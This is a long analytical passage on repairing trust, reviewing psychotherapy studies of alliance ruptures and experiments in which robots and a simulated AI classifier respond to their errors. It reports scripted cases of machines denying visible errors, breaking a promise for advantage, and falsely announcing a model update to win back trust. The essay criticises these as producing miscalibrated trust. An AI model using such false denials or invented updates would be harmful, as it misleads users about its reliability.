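Alliance scores are easy to collect from large numbers of patients, but they probably reflect only the larger ruptures. If a therapist offends a patient early in a session and puts it right twenty minutes later, the patient's score at the end may be unaffected. A rise in scores can also be mistaken for a repair. Suppose a patient usually rates the alliance at about 5.5 out of 7. One week she fills in the form after an argument with her landlord and gives it 4.4, and the next week she gives it 5.5 again. Under the rule in the study of 44 patients described earlier, this counts as a rupture and a repair, even though no repair took place. The rise is an example of regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually low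 score to be followed by a more typical one.

Schenk, Fürer and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Alliance Ruptures and Resolutions in Personality Disorders* that direct and indirect measures agree poorly. They also report that the association between repair and outcome in the 2018 analysis did not depend on the type of measure. The association is therefore less likely to be a product of one flawed method, though the two types could still be measuring different things that are each associated with recovery.

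### Does the repair do the work?

A patient's improvement may lead to a repair. Suppose the patient with the blank thought record starts sleeping better because a noisy neighbour has moved out. She arrives less irritable and now finds her therapist's explanation of the form reasonable, and her alliance score recovers. A study would count her as having a repair and a good outcome, although the repair did nothing for her sleep. Babl and colleagues likewise raise the possibility that poor progress leads to ruptures.

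Differences between patients before treatment could also produce the correlation. The strongest association in the 2011 analysis came from 25 patients in a study of cognitive therapy for avoidant and obsessive-compulsive personality disorders. Schenk and colleagues point out that patients in this study with more severe personality problems at the start had fewer repair episodes. Such patients may well be harder to treat whatever happens in the alliance, and few studies in this field adjust for initial severity.

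The timing of the measurements fits either account. Schenk and colleagues report that the correlation in the 2018 analysis was .13, and not significant, when researchers assessed repair in early sessions, but .38 when they assessed it across the whole treatment. Schenk and colleagues find this encouraging because they think early sessions mostly reflect how a patient relates to people in general, while later ones reflect more of the relationship she has built with her therapist. But reverse causation would produce the same pattern, because patients who are going to improve have often begun to do so by the later sessions.

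Rubel, Zilcha-Mano and colleagues (2018), in *Session-to-Session Effects of Alliance Ruptures in Outpatient CBT*, came closer to separating these explanations. They followed 1,210 patients and 147 therapists through almost 39,000 sessions and tested whether patients came to the session after a rupture with more symptoms than was usual for them. A lasting trait, such as a general mistrust of people, can't explain that kind of difference, since the patient has the trait in every session.

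After sessions in which patients reported a rupture, their symptoms were slightly worse at the next session (a standardised coefficient of .06) and the alliance was weaker (−.10). When patients reported a rupture, they also rated how fully it had been resolved by the end of that session, but this rating predicted neither their symptoms (.01) nor the alliance (.00) at the next one. Unexpectedly, patients who on average rated their ruptures as better repaired finished treatment with more symptoms, after allowing for how unwell they had been at the start.

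Rubel and colleagues urge caution about this last result. Patients with unresolved ruptures may have left treatment sooner, and some may have said a problem was resolved when they did not think so. However, adjusting for how often each patient reported ruptures did not remove the association. A single question is also a crude measure of repair, and some repairs take more than one session. Comparing a patient with herself does not rule out every other cause either, since a bad week at work could both make a session go badly and worsen her symptoms.

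Rubel and colleagues suggest another explanation, that repair may matter more in therapies that treat it as a main route to change than in the CBT they studied. If so, their result limits the claim that repair improves the results of therapy but doesn't refute it. Still, they studied by far the most sessions in this literature, and they found no sign that a repair that satisfied the patient at the end of one session left her better off by the next.

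### Whether therapists notice what their patients report

Therapists can't deliberately repair a rupture that they have missed. In the same study, as in the smaller ones described earlier, therapists reported ruptures more often than patients did (in 34.4% of sessions against 8.5%), but not necessarily in the same sessions. Even if therapists had caught every rupture that patients reported, three quarters of the therapists' reports would concern sessions in which the patient reported none. Some of these may have been real strains that the patient kept private, and others may have been false alarms. More than four fifths were mild, rated at the lowest level above "not at all".

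A therapist's reports of ruptures help in deciding when to act only if they rise and fall with the patient's. A therapist who reported a rupture after every session would never miss one, but the reports would be useless for this purpose. Zilcha-Mano, Eubanks and colleagues (2020), in *Can We Agree We Just Had a Rupture?*, compared the ratings of 162 pairs of patients and therapists, who rated ruptures weekly over 30 sessions. The two sets of ratings did tend to move together. Therapists again reported more ruptures than their patients, but those with a stronger tendency to do so also tended to follow the changes in their patients' ratings more closely, so they were not just raising more false alarms.

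The therapists in this study were randomly assigned to deliver either CBT or brief relational therapy, which treats repairing ruptures as the main way patients change. Only the relational therapists were trained to spot ruptures, partly by looking for them in session videos with a supervisor. They showed more of this watchfulness than the CBT therapists, which suggests training can increase it. But the two groups also practised different therapies, and a therapist who keeps asking about the relationship may change what his patients report as well as what he notices. Whether patient and therapist agreed about ruptures also made more difference to how the next session went in relational therapy than in CBT.

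Recognising a rupture seems to help the alliance more clearly than it helps the patient. Rubel and colleagues found that the alliance suffered less by the end of the next session if both patient and therapist had recognised the rupture than if only one had. They found no such protection for symptoms. Timing may explain part of this difference, because patients rated their symptoms before the next session and the alliance after it, when the therapist had already had a chance to repair the rupture. *Therapists' recognition of alliance ruptures as a moderator of change* (Chen, Atzil-Slonim and colleagues, 2018), an earlier study of 84 clients, found that shared recognition was associated with a larger recovery in the alliance and a smaller decline in functioning. But it inferred ruptures from falling alliance scores, so some of the recovery may be regression to the mean.

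### What happens when therapists learn to repair

An experiment can test whether repairing ruptures causes better results. Researchers train some therapists in repair, leave others to work as usual, and compare how their patients fare.

In the eight training studies that Safran and colleagues pooled in 2011, patients improved greatly from the start to the end of treatment (r = .65). Many would have improved anyway, with time or with an untrained therapist. In the seven studies that had a comparison group, the advantage of training was only r = .15. One of these studies compared 11 patients in therapy with 10 on a waiting list, which tests whether therapy is better than no therapy. Excluding this study reduced the figure to .11, which was still statistically significant.

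The 2018 meta-analysis pooled six studies with 276 trainees and found no significant effect on patients' outcomes (p = .28). Its estimate was again .11, so it doesn't show that an earlier benefit disappeared. An effect of that size means the patient with the trained therapist would do better in about 56 of 100 pairs. The 95% interval, from −.09 to .30, includes slight harm, no effect, and an effect as large as the association between repair and outcome.

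Two trials in the 2011 review show why a weak result is hard to interpret. One compared brief relational therapy with CBT and with short-term psychodynamic therapy, and found almost no difference (r = .02). Because CBT and short-term psychodynamic therapy are both serious treatments, doing about as well as they do is not a poor result. In the other trial, the second Vanderbilt study, some of the therapists' skills got worse after training, and most therapists did not reach basic competence in the therapy they were learning. It is therefore better evidence about the difficulty of training therapists than about the value of repair.

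Drug and Alcohol Findings suggests that the null result may reflect too few studies, and advises therapists to act as though repair helps until someone shows otherwise. *Responding to Key Process Markers as a Focus of Psychotherapy Training* points out that, in the 2018 analysis, training was associated with better outcomes in treatments close to CBT than in psychodynamic ones. It also acknowledges that there is little evidence on which repair strategy suits which kind of rupture. *A 21st Century Principle-Based Training Approach to Psychotherapy*, a 2024 article, states that six studies have shown that the training fosters repair and improves patients' outcomes. The pooled result does not support such a confident claim, and the article's first two authors are developing an online version of the training.

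The difference between types of therapy is suggestive, but it comes from a handful of studies in which the type of therapy overlaps with other features. In the 2011 review, the treatments closest to CBT were mostly also the shortest, and they treated depression and anxiety, while the longer relational and dynamic treatments were for personality disorders or interpersonal problems. The method, the length or the patients could therefore explain the difference. In the 2018 analysis, training helped more where fewer patients had personality disorders. If the patients do explain the difference, it fits poorly with Zilcha-Mano and Muran's view that repair should be the main work of treatment for people with severe interpersonal struggles. The larger benefit of training in CBT also fits poorly with Rubel and colleagues' suggestion that repair matters less there. Perhaps CBT therapists gain more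 from the training because their usual preparation gives less attention to the relationship.

Other trials give more support to repair, though not on symptoms. In one, described by Safran and colleagues, researchers identified patients who seemed to be heading for failure in CBT or psychodynamic therapy and offered them a change of treatment. Those who accepted were randomly assigned to a therapist supervised in repair or to the other standard treatment. More patients in the repair group stayed in therapy. In a 2018 trial that Schenk and colleagues review, Muran's team gave therapists repair training after either session 8 or session 16 of a 30-session CBT programme. Therapists then blamed and directed their patients less and affirmed them more, and patients spoke up more. Patients who spoke up more also had better outcomes, but this doesn't show that the training improved outcomes, because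 patients who were already recovering may have found it easier to speak up.

A larger trial could provide stronger evidence. *Modified Alliance-Focused Training with Doubling as an integrative approach* (Gumz, Kästner and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned German study of 120 trainee therapists and 240 patients with depression, both randomly assigned. Neither the patients nor the interviewers who assess them know which group the therapist is in. The main test is whether depressive symptoms have fallen further after 20 weeks in patients whose therapists received this training, with follow-ups to three years. Gumz and colleagues acknowledge that therapists may have had too little supervision by then, since they receive it only once every four sessions, or about five times in 20 weeks. *Effects of deliberate practice and structured feedback in psychotherapy training (DeeP)* (Berning, Sell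 and colleagues, 2024), another German protocol, describes a randomised trial of repeated skills practice and feedback for trainees, with rupture repair among its topics.

### Recovery as the test of a repair

Because these studies track the patient's health, they can show when a repair satisfied everyone involved but did not improve the patient's health. Most experiments on robots and AI advisers can't show this kind of failure, because they measure success by trust itself. Effectiveness Bank Bulletin's *The alliance in motivational enhancement therapy and counseling as usual* summarises an American study of counselling for people dependent mainly on alcohol or cocaine. Some counsellors built relationships that led to better results, but those who built the best relationships were not, on average, the most effective, so ranking counsellors by how well they got on with clients would have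 misjudged their effectiveness.

In AI advice, the nearest equivalent to a patient's recovery is the quality of the user's decisions. When a tax assistant's apology restores a user's trust, the repair has improved results only if she then files more of her returns correctly.

Recovery still doesn't measure whether a patient's trust is calibrated. Gumz and colleagues note that up to 41% of patients treated for depression don't reliably improve, so a patient who doubts that her therapy is working may be right. If a good conversation restores her trust in a treatment that doesn't suit her, that trust is misplaced immediately, but a study of outcomes will show only a poor result months later. If her depression lifts on its own, the study will show a success even though her trust was misplaced.

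Staying in therapy is an even less certain sign of benefit. *The Relationship of Early Alliance Ruptures and Their Resolution to Process*, a 2009 study of 128 patients by Muran, Safran and colleagues, found that those whose early ruptures were resolved were more likely to remain in treatment (r = .29). Remaining is good for a patient if the treatment is helping her, but bad if she would do better elsewhere. Gumz and colleagues partly allow for this, since they will test for an effect on dropout only after testing for one on symptoms. They reason that keeping patients in therapy may matter less if they don't get better, though they add that dropout could deserve a separate test.

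None of the three meta-analyses compared patients' trust with how likely their treatment was to help them. Some clinics already collect data that would help make this comparison. In routine outcome monitoring, patients regularly fill in symptom questionnaires, and a statistical model alerts the therapist when a patient is not recovering as predicted. *Responding to Key Process Markers* reports convincing evidence that this feedback improves results, most of all for patients who are off track. Researchers could also ask patients after each session how much they expect the therapy to help, and compare their answers with the model's predictions. Although the predictions would be imperfect, the comparison would show whether a repair had brought a patient's expectations closer to her prospects. After such a repair, a patient in the wrong treatment might expect less of it and ask for another.

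## Robots that make repeated mistakes

A researcher who programs a robot decides how often it will fail, whereas a therapist can only estimate how likely a treatment is to help a patient. In principle, the researcher can therefore easily check whether people trust the robot as much as its record warrants. In most robot experiments, however, researchers have tested only whether trust ratings rise when a robot that has made mistakes apologises or explains itself.

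### Three wrong boxes

Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *Three Strikes and you are out!*, tested four ways for a robot to repair trust when it kept making the same mistake. According to a news release from the University of Michigan School of Information, *Robot* (2023), 240 people took part. Each worked with a robot in a simulated warehouse to put ten boxes on a conveyor belt. As Esterwood describes the task, the robot presents a box, and the person compares its serial number with the one on a display and tells the robot where to put it. The team gains a point for each correct box it processes and loses one for each incorrect box. The robot picked the wrong box three times and responded to each error with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. Each participant heard only one of these strategies.

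*Robots who goof*, from the University of Michigan School of Information, reports what the robot said after its mistakes in an earlier experiment on the same task, with 164 people. The apology was "I'm sorry I got the wrong box" and the promise was "I'll do better next time and get the right box". In the denial, the robot said that it had picked the correct box and that something else must have gone wrong. The explanation was "I see that was the wrong serial number". Participants could see that the denial was false because both numbers were in front of them. The explanation was true, but it left out why the robot had picked that box and when it might do so again.

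After the task, participants rated three aspects of the robot's trustworthiness: ability, integrity and benevolence (whether it acts for others and not for its own gain). No strategy fully restored its overall trustworthiness or its perceived ability or integrity. Apologies, explanations and promises restored its perceived benevolence equally well. Denials were the least effective throughout.

The robot's words persuaded people that it meant well, but not that it was good at picking boxes. Meaning well has no bearing on whether it will pick the next box correctly, and it was not good at the task, making three errors in ten boxes.

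Robert took the result to support the adage "three strikes and you're out". But Esterwood and Robert measured trustworthiness only once, at the end, so the experiment can't show that the third error was decisive. For the same reason, "fully restored" must mean that participants rated the robot as highly as some other group did, presumably one whose robot made no errors, and not that they returned to their own earlier ratings. In another experiment, Esterwood measured trust after each of three errors and found that repairs made a significant difference only after the second, which is hard to reconcile with a three-strikes rule.

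It is also unclear how much these ratings affected the work, because a participant who could compare two serial numbers at a glance could handle every box correctly even if she thought the robot was hopeless. Lee and See's definition of trust requires some vulnerability, and she risked little more than a few seconds and a point.

### What the errors should have taught

Suppose a participant begins by expecting the robot to be right 95% of the time, and holds this expectation as firmly as if she had already watched it pick 20 boxes and get 19 right. She then adds each new box to the count. If the wrong boxes come third, sixth and ninth, her expectation changes like this:

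| | Just before the error | Just after it |
|---|---|---|
| First error | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 21 of 23 (91.3%) |
| Second error | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 23 of 26 (88.5%) |
| Third error | 25 of 28 (89.3%) | 25 of 29 (86.2%) |

She finishes the task expecting the robot to get about 87% of boxes right, which is still too high for a robot that got seven in ten right. If she had held her first expectation only as firmly as one based on four boxes, she would finish at 77%. Her expectation shouldn't return to 95%, and in both cases it doesn't. In Esterwood and Robert's data, a person who learned from the robot's record in this way would count as someone whose trust the robot had failed to repair.

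The first error also lowers her expectation the most (by 4.2 percentage points, compared with 3.5 and 3.1), because she has seen fewer boxes by then. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) cites an experiment by Nesset and colleagues in which trust fell most sharply after the first failure and less after later ones. Ordinary learning would also produce this pattern, which researchers sometimes interpret as shock followed by resignation.

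Learning explains the lower ratings of ability better than the lower ratings of integrity, because getting the wrong box is poor evidence of dishonesty. However, participants who heard the robot promise to get the right box and then saw it fail again had reason to doubt its word, as did those who heard it deny an error they could see. It is less clear why participants who heard a true explanation also rated the robot's integrity lower. They may have found it insincere for the robot to acknowledge the same mistake three times and never correct it.

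### Repair compared with no repair

To know whether a repair helps, researchers need to compare a robot that attempts one after an error with a robot that says nothing. Esterwood and Robert later pooled 22 studies that included this comparison, with 3,763 participants in all. Their 2022 survey also covered 22 studies but did not pool the results. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025), the university's account, reports that repair had a statistically significant effect, which Esterwood called "so small that it's not practically meaningful". Apologies and explanations worked best.

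By convention, an effect is small if the averages of two groups differ by about 0.2 standard deviations. If each person who heard a repair were paired at random with someone who did not, an effect of that size would mean that the person who heard it trusted the robot more in about 56 of 100 pairs. The association between repaired ruptures and recovery in psychotherapy is about three times as large, but it does not come from experiments.

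A small average effect can mean that repairs do little anywhere, or that they help in some conditions and do harm in others. Pak and Rovira note that the 2022 survey found no consistent effects and little theory to explain the differences, and that success may depend on circumstances. Esterwood lists several that might matter, namely timing, the number, type and severity of the errors, how human the robot looks, and people's attitudes to robots. In the experiment with 164 people, for example, a human-like robot that apologised, denied or promised seemed to have less integrity than a machine-like robot that used the same words. In another experiment, people's attitudes to robots changed the effect of promises but not of the other strategies.

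Studies also disagree on whether a robot should accept blame. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), a paper on detecting and repairing robot failures, cites experiments in which apologies that accepted blame worked better than denials, and in which a denial could be worse than no repair. But *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites a navigation experiment by Bai and Chen in which the most effective explanation blamed external factors. Such an explanation helps people only if it's true, since a false one misleads them about when the robot will fail.

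The warehouse robot made the same mistakes with each group but used different words. A weak effect from the wording isn't necessarily disappointing, because a large one would have meant that people's trust depended more on a stock phrase than on what they had just watched the robot do.

### Broken promises and compensation

A robot's promise to improve can raise trust a good deal at first. Tabatabaei and colleagues describe one experiment in which such a promise raised trust significantly more than an explanation did. They also describe an experiment by Nesset and colleagues in which the robot promised to improve and then failed again. Trust then fell further than if the robot had not responded to its first failure at all. *WSM-Aware HRI* treats this as a warning against overcommitment.

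The steeper fall also makes sense as learning. When the robot fails again, someone who believed its promise has to revise both how often they think it gets things right and how much they think its promises are worth, while someone who heard no promise has to revise only the first. If the robot had improved, the promise would have been useful advance notice. So whether a promise is a good repair depends on whether the robot has changed internally, which the person can't see when she hears the promise.

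A robot can also break a promise for its own advantage. *I don't believe you* (2019) reports an experiment with 82 people. According to Nagy's master's thesis, *Trust in human-robot collaboration* (2023), the robot promised not to use a power-up against the other player, then used it. The robot presented the violation as a matter of either competence or integrity, and either apologised for it or denied it. People were significantly more likely to retaliate against the robot when it presented the violation as one of integrity and denied it.

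This is nearly the reverse of what Kim and colleagues found with their job candidate, who did better by denying an integrity violation than by apologising for it. Their students had only heard an accusation, so the denial might have been true, whereas the players were in the game when the robot acted against them. Most errors by robots and chatbots are more like the one in the game, since the user is present when they happen and can often check them. That may be why denial so often ranks last among repair strategies in robot experiments. Denial could still work where users can't check, as with an answer about an unfamiliar subject.

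Compensation has received much less attention, but early results are good. In *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025), people took part in an online task with a robot that repeatedly let them down, through either poor performance or immoral conduct. The robot then responded with an apology, a denial, an explanation, an offer of compensation or silence. Compensation was the most effective response, increasing trust and people's willingness to work with the robot again and reducing their discomfort. *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) compared apology, denial and compensation, and found that denial caused the most discomfort and that people who are generally inclined to trust were more receptive to apologies.

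Working again with a robot that compensates for its errors can be reasonable even if the robot is no more reliable than before. Suppose a correct choice earns one point, a wrong one loses one point, and the robot is right 70% of the time. Working with it then earns an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points a turn. If the robot gives back half of every loss, the average rises to 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55 points. This gives people more reason to choose the robot, even though its next choice is no more likely to be right. The increase in willingness to collaborate is therefore easier to justify than an increase in trust, unless people took the offer of compensation as a sign that somebody had an interest in preventing further losses.

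### Errors, choices and explanations

A robot may also harm a person's interests while doing exactly what its designers intended. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, compared such choices with errors in a study of 44 students, who played scouts in a military computer game. A guide, either a soldier or a four-legged robot, led them through terrain with hidden explosives. It steered them past the first explosive, but after its second instruction another went off a few metres ahead, hurting nobody in the game. The guide later explained either that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive or that it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. Each student played two missions with the same type of guide and heard one explanation in each.

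| Rating (1 to 5) | Before the explosion | After it | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error: ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error: benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error: integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice: ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice: benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice: integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

When the guide blamed its sensor, ratings of its benevolence and integrity returned almost to their starting levels. When it said it had chosen speed, its integrity rating stayed low and its benevolence rating fell further. Ability ratings partly recovered in both cases. Students responded the same way to the robot and the soldier, but both were characters on a screen, which may have made them seem more alike than a real robot and soldier would.

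The second explanation did not raise ratings, but the students learned from it that the guide would risk their safety to save time. Someone who learns this should rate the guide's concern for her lower. Kox and colleagues make a similar point, calling falling trust "a logical and functional adaptive response" to malfunctions and other unexpected behaviour, since the goal is calibrated trust rather than maximum trust.

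The recovery in trust after the sensor explanation is harder to defend. Kox and colleagues expected the admission to hold back ratings of ability, because a weak sensor might miss the next explosive too. Some students apparently separated the guide from its equipment and blamed only the sensor. Blaming only the sensor may be fair to a soldier, but a scout who follows him is in the same danger whichever is at fault. Part of the recovery may also have had nothing to do with the explanation. Every student both heard an explanation and walked on for a while without further explosions before giving the last rating, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

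Webb and colleagues can separate the two because half of their 38 participants received no real explanation. Participants put out fires in a computer game with a robot that came when they called. Halfway through the game, it did not come. It told one group only "I'm busy" and told the other that it first had to help someone evacuate the building. In both groups, the robot did have to help with an evacuation. After 30 seconds, it was available again, and the rest of the game was the same for everyone.

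On a scale from 1 to 10, trust fell from 8.11 to 4.26 in the group without an explanation and from 7.95 to 4.74 in the group with one. By the end, it had risen to 6.21 and 7.89 respectively, a significant difference (p = .026). So the explanation didn't reduce the drop in trust, but it helped trust recover afterwards. Trust still rose by 1.95 points without an explanation, compared with 3.15 with one, so the robot's return to work may account for more than half of the recovery.

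A longer trust questionnaire, given before and after the game, provides weaker evidence that the explanation helped. Scores fell by 6.35 points without the explanation and 5.79 with it. These drops are almost the same size, though Webb and colleagues emphasise that only the first was statistically significant.

This is one of the few cases where higher trust was plainly more accurate. The robot had not malfunctioned, and it had left the player for a good reason. People who heard only "I'm busy" could not know this, and some may have concluded that the robot was unreliable or indifferent. The explanation corrected that belief. The same explanation from a robot that was stuck would presumably have raised trust just as much.

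### A robot that notices its own mistakes

A robot has to detect an error before it can explain it. Tabatabaei and colleagues tested how much this matters by having a physical robot and each of 54 people take turns placing pieces in six puzzles. In the second, fourth and sixth puzzles, the robot failed in one of three ways. It froze for 15 seconds with a piece in its gripper, put a triangle where a parallelogram should go, or failed to close its gripper fully and moved on as if it were holding the piece. After a failure, it continued without comment, said that something might have gone wrong and asked the person to fix it if necessary, or named the error and apologised. When it named the error, it also started to correct the wrong placement or failed grip itself.

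After the misplaced piece and the failed grip, people trusted the robot significantly more if it acknowledged the problem than if it said nothing. A vague acknowledgement with a request for help worked about as well as a diagnosis followed by a correction. After the freeze, acknowledgement made no significant difference to trust, perhaps because many people had thought the robot was just processing.

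Acknowledging an error can help people judge themselves as well as the robot. One participant said the misplaced piece "made me believe I was analysing the puzzle wrong". Safran and Kraus make the same argument for a therapist's admissions of fault. A robot that reliably flagged its own errors would also improve calibration in the sense of resolution, because people would know which pieces to check. In this experiment, though, the robot spoke only after errors that were mostly easy to see. A harder and more useful test would be whether it could flag errors that a person would miss.

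Eighteen participants saw the same kind of failure three times, and the other 36 saw each kind once. According to the paper's abstract, repeating the same failure damaged trust and perceived intelligence less, but the difference in trust was not significant (p = .36). Participants did rate the robot as less intelligent when its second failure differed from its first, but this gap disappeared after the third failure. The test of the paper's claim that a severe failure hurts trust more when it follows a mild one was not significant either (p = .19). It is still plausible that repeating the same failure does less damage, because people can work around a robot that always drops the same piece, while three different faults suggest that it will develop more.

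Trust started at 6.66 out of 7 and fell to 5.69 after the first failure. After that, the number of failures made no significant difference to it. Three of the six puzzles had no failure, and the researchers had told participants at the start to expect occasional minor errors. Perhaps by the second failure most participants already had a fair idea of what the robot was like.

### Following a robot out of a building

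Experiments on emergency evacuation first showed how much the timing of a trust repair can matter. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015), a robot made a mistake while guiding people through a simulated office building. It then apologised, promised to do better or gave them another reason to trust it. More people followed the robot in the emergency if it did this during the emergency rather than just after its mistake. Nayyar and Wagner (2018) examined why in *When Should a Robot Apologize?* and described timing as the most important result of the earlier work.

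An apology contains the same information about a robot's sense of direction whenever people hear it. If it changes their decision only when they hear it while choosing, it seems to work more as a prompt than as evidence. Later results on timing conflict. Nagy cites research in which apologies worked better shortly after the violation. The explanation in Webb and colleagues' study was given at the moment of refusal, but its benefit took several minutes of play to appear.

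In another experiment, which Robinette and colleagues published in 2016, people followed a robot in a staged emergency without it having to repair their trust. Each of 26 people first followed a real robot to a meeting room, and for half of them it navigated badly on the way. Minutes later, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. All 26 followed the robot towards an exit they didn't know, although they could have left the way they had come in.

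People may have suspected a staged emergency, or assumed that a robot in a university building during a fire alarm was there for a reason. Even so, half of them had just seen the robot navigate badly, and this did not stop them from relying on it. Nayyar and Wagner describe a potentially dangerous tendency to trust robots beyond what they can do. An apology that persuaded even more people to follow such a robot would count as a successful repair in most of the experiments above, but following it in a real fire could kill them.

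### Whether the robot deserves another chance

Esterwood and Robert worry about the opposite mistake of trusting a robot too little. In the university's news release on the three-error experiment, Esterwood says a robot may learn from its errors but never get the chance to show it. Robert adds that employees may work around a robot they distrust, perform worse as a result and even lose their jobs. Esterwood advises that robots master a new task before they try to repair trust, which would give people a reason to believe an apology.

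The warehouse experiment didn't test this, because the robot kept making mistakes. People were right to lower their ratings of its ability, but it's impossible to tell whether they lowered them too much or too little, because a questionnaire rating doesn't translate into a number of boxes.

Experience can also raise trust in an imperfect machine without any apology. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite a study by Kahr and colleagues of logistics professionals who came to trust an AI planning system more over time, although it still made errors. Their trust was well founded because they had learned where the system goes wrong, and could anticipate its suggestions and adjust them slightly. In another study they cite, by Alzahrani and colleagues, people's trust in a robot rose over several sessions while its error rate stayed the same. It is less clear whether that increase was well founded, since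 people may have started out too wary or may have grown used to the errors.

A small change to the warehouse task would distinguish learning from failed repair. After the robot's third error and apology, researchers could ask each participant how many of the next ten boxes it will get right. They could then give one group a corrected robot and another the old one, and ask again after each box. Right after the apology, a forecast of about seven would be accurate for the old robot. If the apology truthfully explained what the engineers had fixed, it should raise the forecast for the corrected robot before the first new box arrives.

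## An AI classifier whose accuracy stayed the same while its message varied

The warehouse robot kept picking wrong boxes whatever it said, so that experiment can't show how people respond to a machine that gets better. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) tested this in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, using a simulated AI that was accurate, then mostly wrong, then accurate again. Its accuracy followed the same course for everyone, and only the message before the last phase differed. One message announced an update to the AI's model, but there was no model to update because the researchers had set the AI's answers in advance.

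Half of the 300 participants worked on shapes and half on animals. Each saw three sets of ten pictures, which the AI identified with 80%, then 20%, then 80% accuracy. After the second set, the AI apologised, denied its mistakes, promised to improve, announced the update or said nothing. Each of these five conditions had 30 participants per task.

### Pictures that people could and couldn't check

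Half of the pictures showed familiar shapes or animals, such as circles and rectangles or cats and horses. The others showed obscure animals, such as the markhor and the perentie, or shapes that the researchers had invented and named, such as "Scleratice" and "Pyrangle". Three seconds after a picture appeared, the AI named it ("I am certain this animal is a Kakapo"). The participant then said whether she thought the AI was right. Nobody told her whether she had judged correctly.

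People can easily tell a rectangle from a triangle, so they could use the familiar pictures to judge how well the AI was doing. With unfamiliar pictures, they had little to judge by except the AI's record. Participants correctly judged the AI's answers for 99.7% of familiar shapes and 90.4% of familiar animals, but for only about half of the unfamiliar pictures (49.8% and 49.2%).

People used the AI's answers about familiar pictures to judge its answers about unfamiliar ones. The odds that they accepted an answer about an unfamiliar picture were about 1.6 times as high when the AI had just named a familiar one correctly as when it had just named one incorrectly. Someone who accepts 50% of such answers after a mistake would accept about 62% after a correct answer. This rule is sensible if the AI is equally good at both kinds of picture, but Pareek and colleagues warn that it misleads people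 otherwise. A user who tests a tax assistant on common deductions, which she knows well, may overtrust it on rare ones.

But the rule did little to help participants in this experiment. If the AI was equally accurate on both kinds of picture, a participant who accepted every answer about the unfamiliar ones would have judged 60% of them correctly. Accepting an answer only when the AI had just got a familiar picture right would have raised this to about 68%, because most correct answers came in the accurate phases. Participants actually scored about 50%, no better than chance.

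That score also suggests undertrust. Suppose people couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones within a phase, and accepted no more answers in the inaccurate phase than in the accurate ones. Then a score of only 50% means they accepted at most about half of the answers about unfamiliar pictures in the accurate phases, when four in five were right. A message that persuaded them to accept more answers in the last phase could have improved their decisions.

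### What the messages did to trust

Participants rated their trust after each phase on a scale from 1 to 7. The inaccurate phase cut the average from 3.94 to 3.20 for shapes and from 4.42 to 3.72 for animals.

All four messages began by saying that the participant seemed to have been mistrusting the AI and ended with the hope that the participant could trust it again. In between, the apology said sorry for any mistakes, the denial said the answers had been right, and the promise said the AI would do better. The update message linked the AI's performance to its machine learning model and stated that this model "has just been updated", without explaining what had changed or claiming that the errors were fixed.

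The table shows how much each message changed final trust compared with no message, adjusted for people's earlier ratings and their general attitude to automation. The figures for the last three messages were calculated by subtraction, using the differences that Pareek and colleagues report.

| Message | Shapes | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | +0.71 | +0.72 |
| Apology | +0.32 | +0.26 |
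| Promise | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Denial | −0.24 | −0.34 |

Only the update message repaired trust clearly better than silence. Its advantage was about as large as the whole fall in trust after ten mostly wrong answers. Pareek and colleagues also call the apology substantially effective, but they report a significant difference only between it and the denial. The promise made no difference, although the AI did improve. One participant dismissed the promise because one from a machine "is not authentic".

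According to Pareek and colleagues, trust ended higher after the announced update than it had been in the first phase, but they don't report a test of that difference. Participants said they had assumed an updated model would be more accurate, and one had become less suspicious that the AI was giving wrong answers on purpose. Pareek and colleagues suggest that the message gave people an outside cause for the errors. That is an odd outside cause, because the model produces the AI's answers. The students who forgave a military guide for its weak sensor similarly treated the sensor as separate from the guide.

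Two design details complicate the comparison. Only the update message came with a six-second pause, which the researchers added to make it more believable. People who received no message also weren't reminded that they had been mistrusting the AI, so the missing message wasn't the only difference between them and the people who received one.

### How much trust the record warranted

A participant who counts only the last phase should expect the AI to be right 80% of the time. Over all 30 pictures, it was right 8 + 2 + 8 = 18 times, or 60%. Neither figure gives an obvious reason to trust the AI more at the end than after the first phase, when it had also been right 80% of the time. The paper also says that the AI made its "sole mistake" in each accurate phase on the seventh picture, which would raise the figures to 90% and 67% but not change the argument.

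Such a rise could be reasonable in one case. Suppose a participant starts out wary and expects the AI to be right half the time, as firmly as if she had checked ten of its answers and found five right. In the first phase she can check its answers on five familiar pictures, and four are right, so her count is now 9 out of 15, or 60%. If she believes the update removed whatever went wrong in the second phase, she can ignore that phase and add four more right answers out of five from the third. Her count is then 13 out of 20, or 65%, which is higher than before and still below the AI's real accuracy. Her reasoning is sound, but it depends on a false belief that the researchers gave her.

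A true update justifies disregarding earlier answers to the extent that it replaced whatever caused the errors. If the developer replaces a faulty model, the old answers are evidence about a system that no longer exists. If the developer has only changed the interface, all 30 answers still count. A period of poor accuracy can also remain evidence about the developer after the model has been replaced. A company that once released a model with 20% accuracy without noticing may do it again, so the user could reasonably give the next answer an 80% chance of being correct and still be wary of the next release.

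Users seldom know what an update changed, but they can test the updated AI. Suppose that before the last phase, a participant thinks the AI may now be right 80% of the time or may still be right only 20% of the time. Each answer she can check multiplies the odds of 80% accuracy by four if it is right and divides them by four if it is wrong. Four right answers and one wrong one therefore multiply the odds by 4³ = 64.

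| Her belief that the update worked | Expected accuracy before the last phase | Belief after five familiar pictures | Expected accuracy then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 88% | 73% |
| 90% | 74% | 99.8% | 80% |

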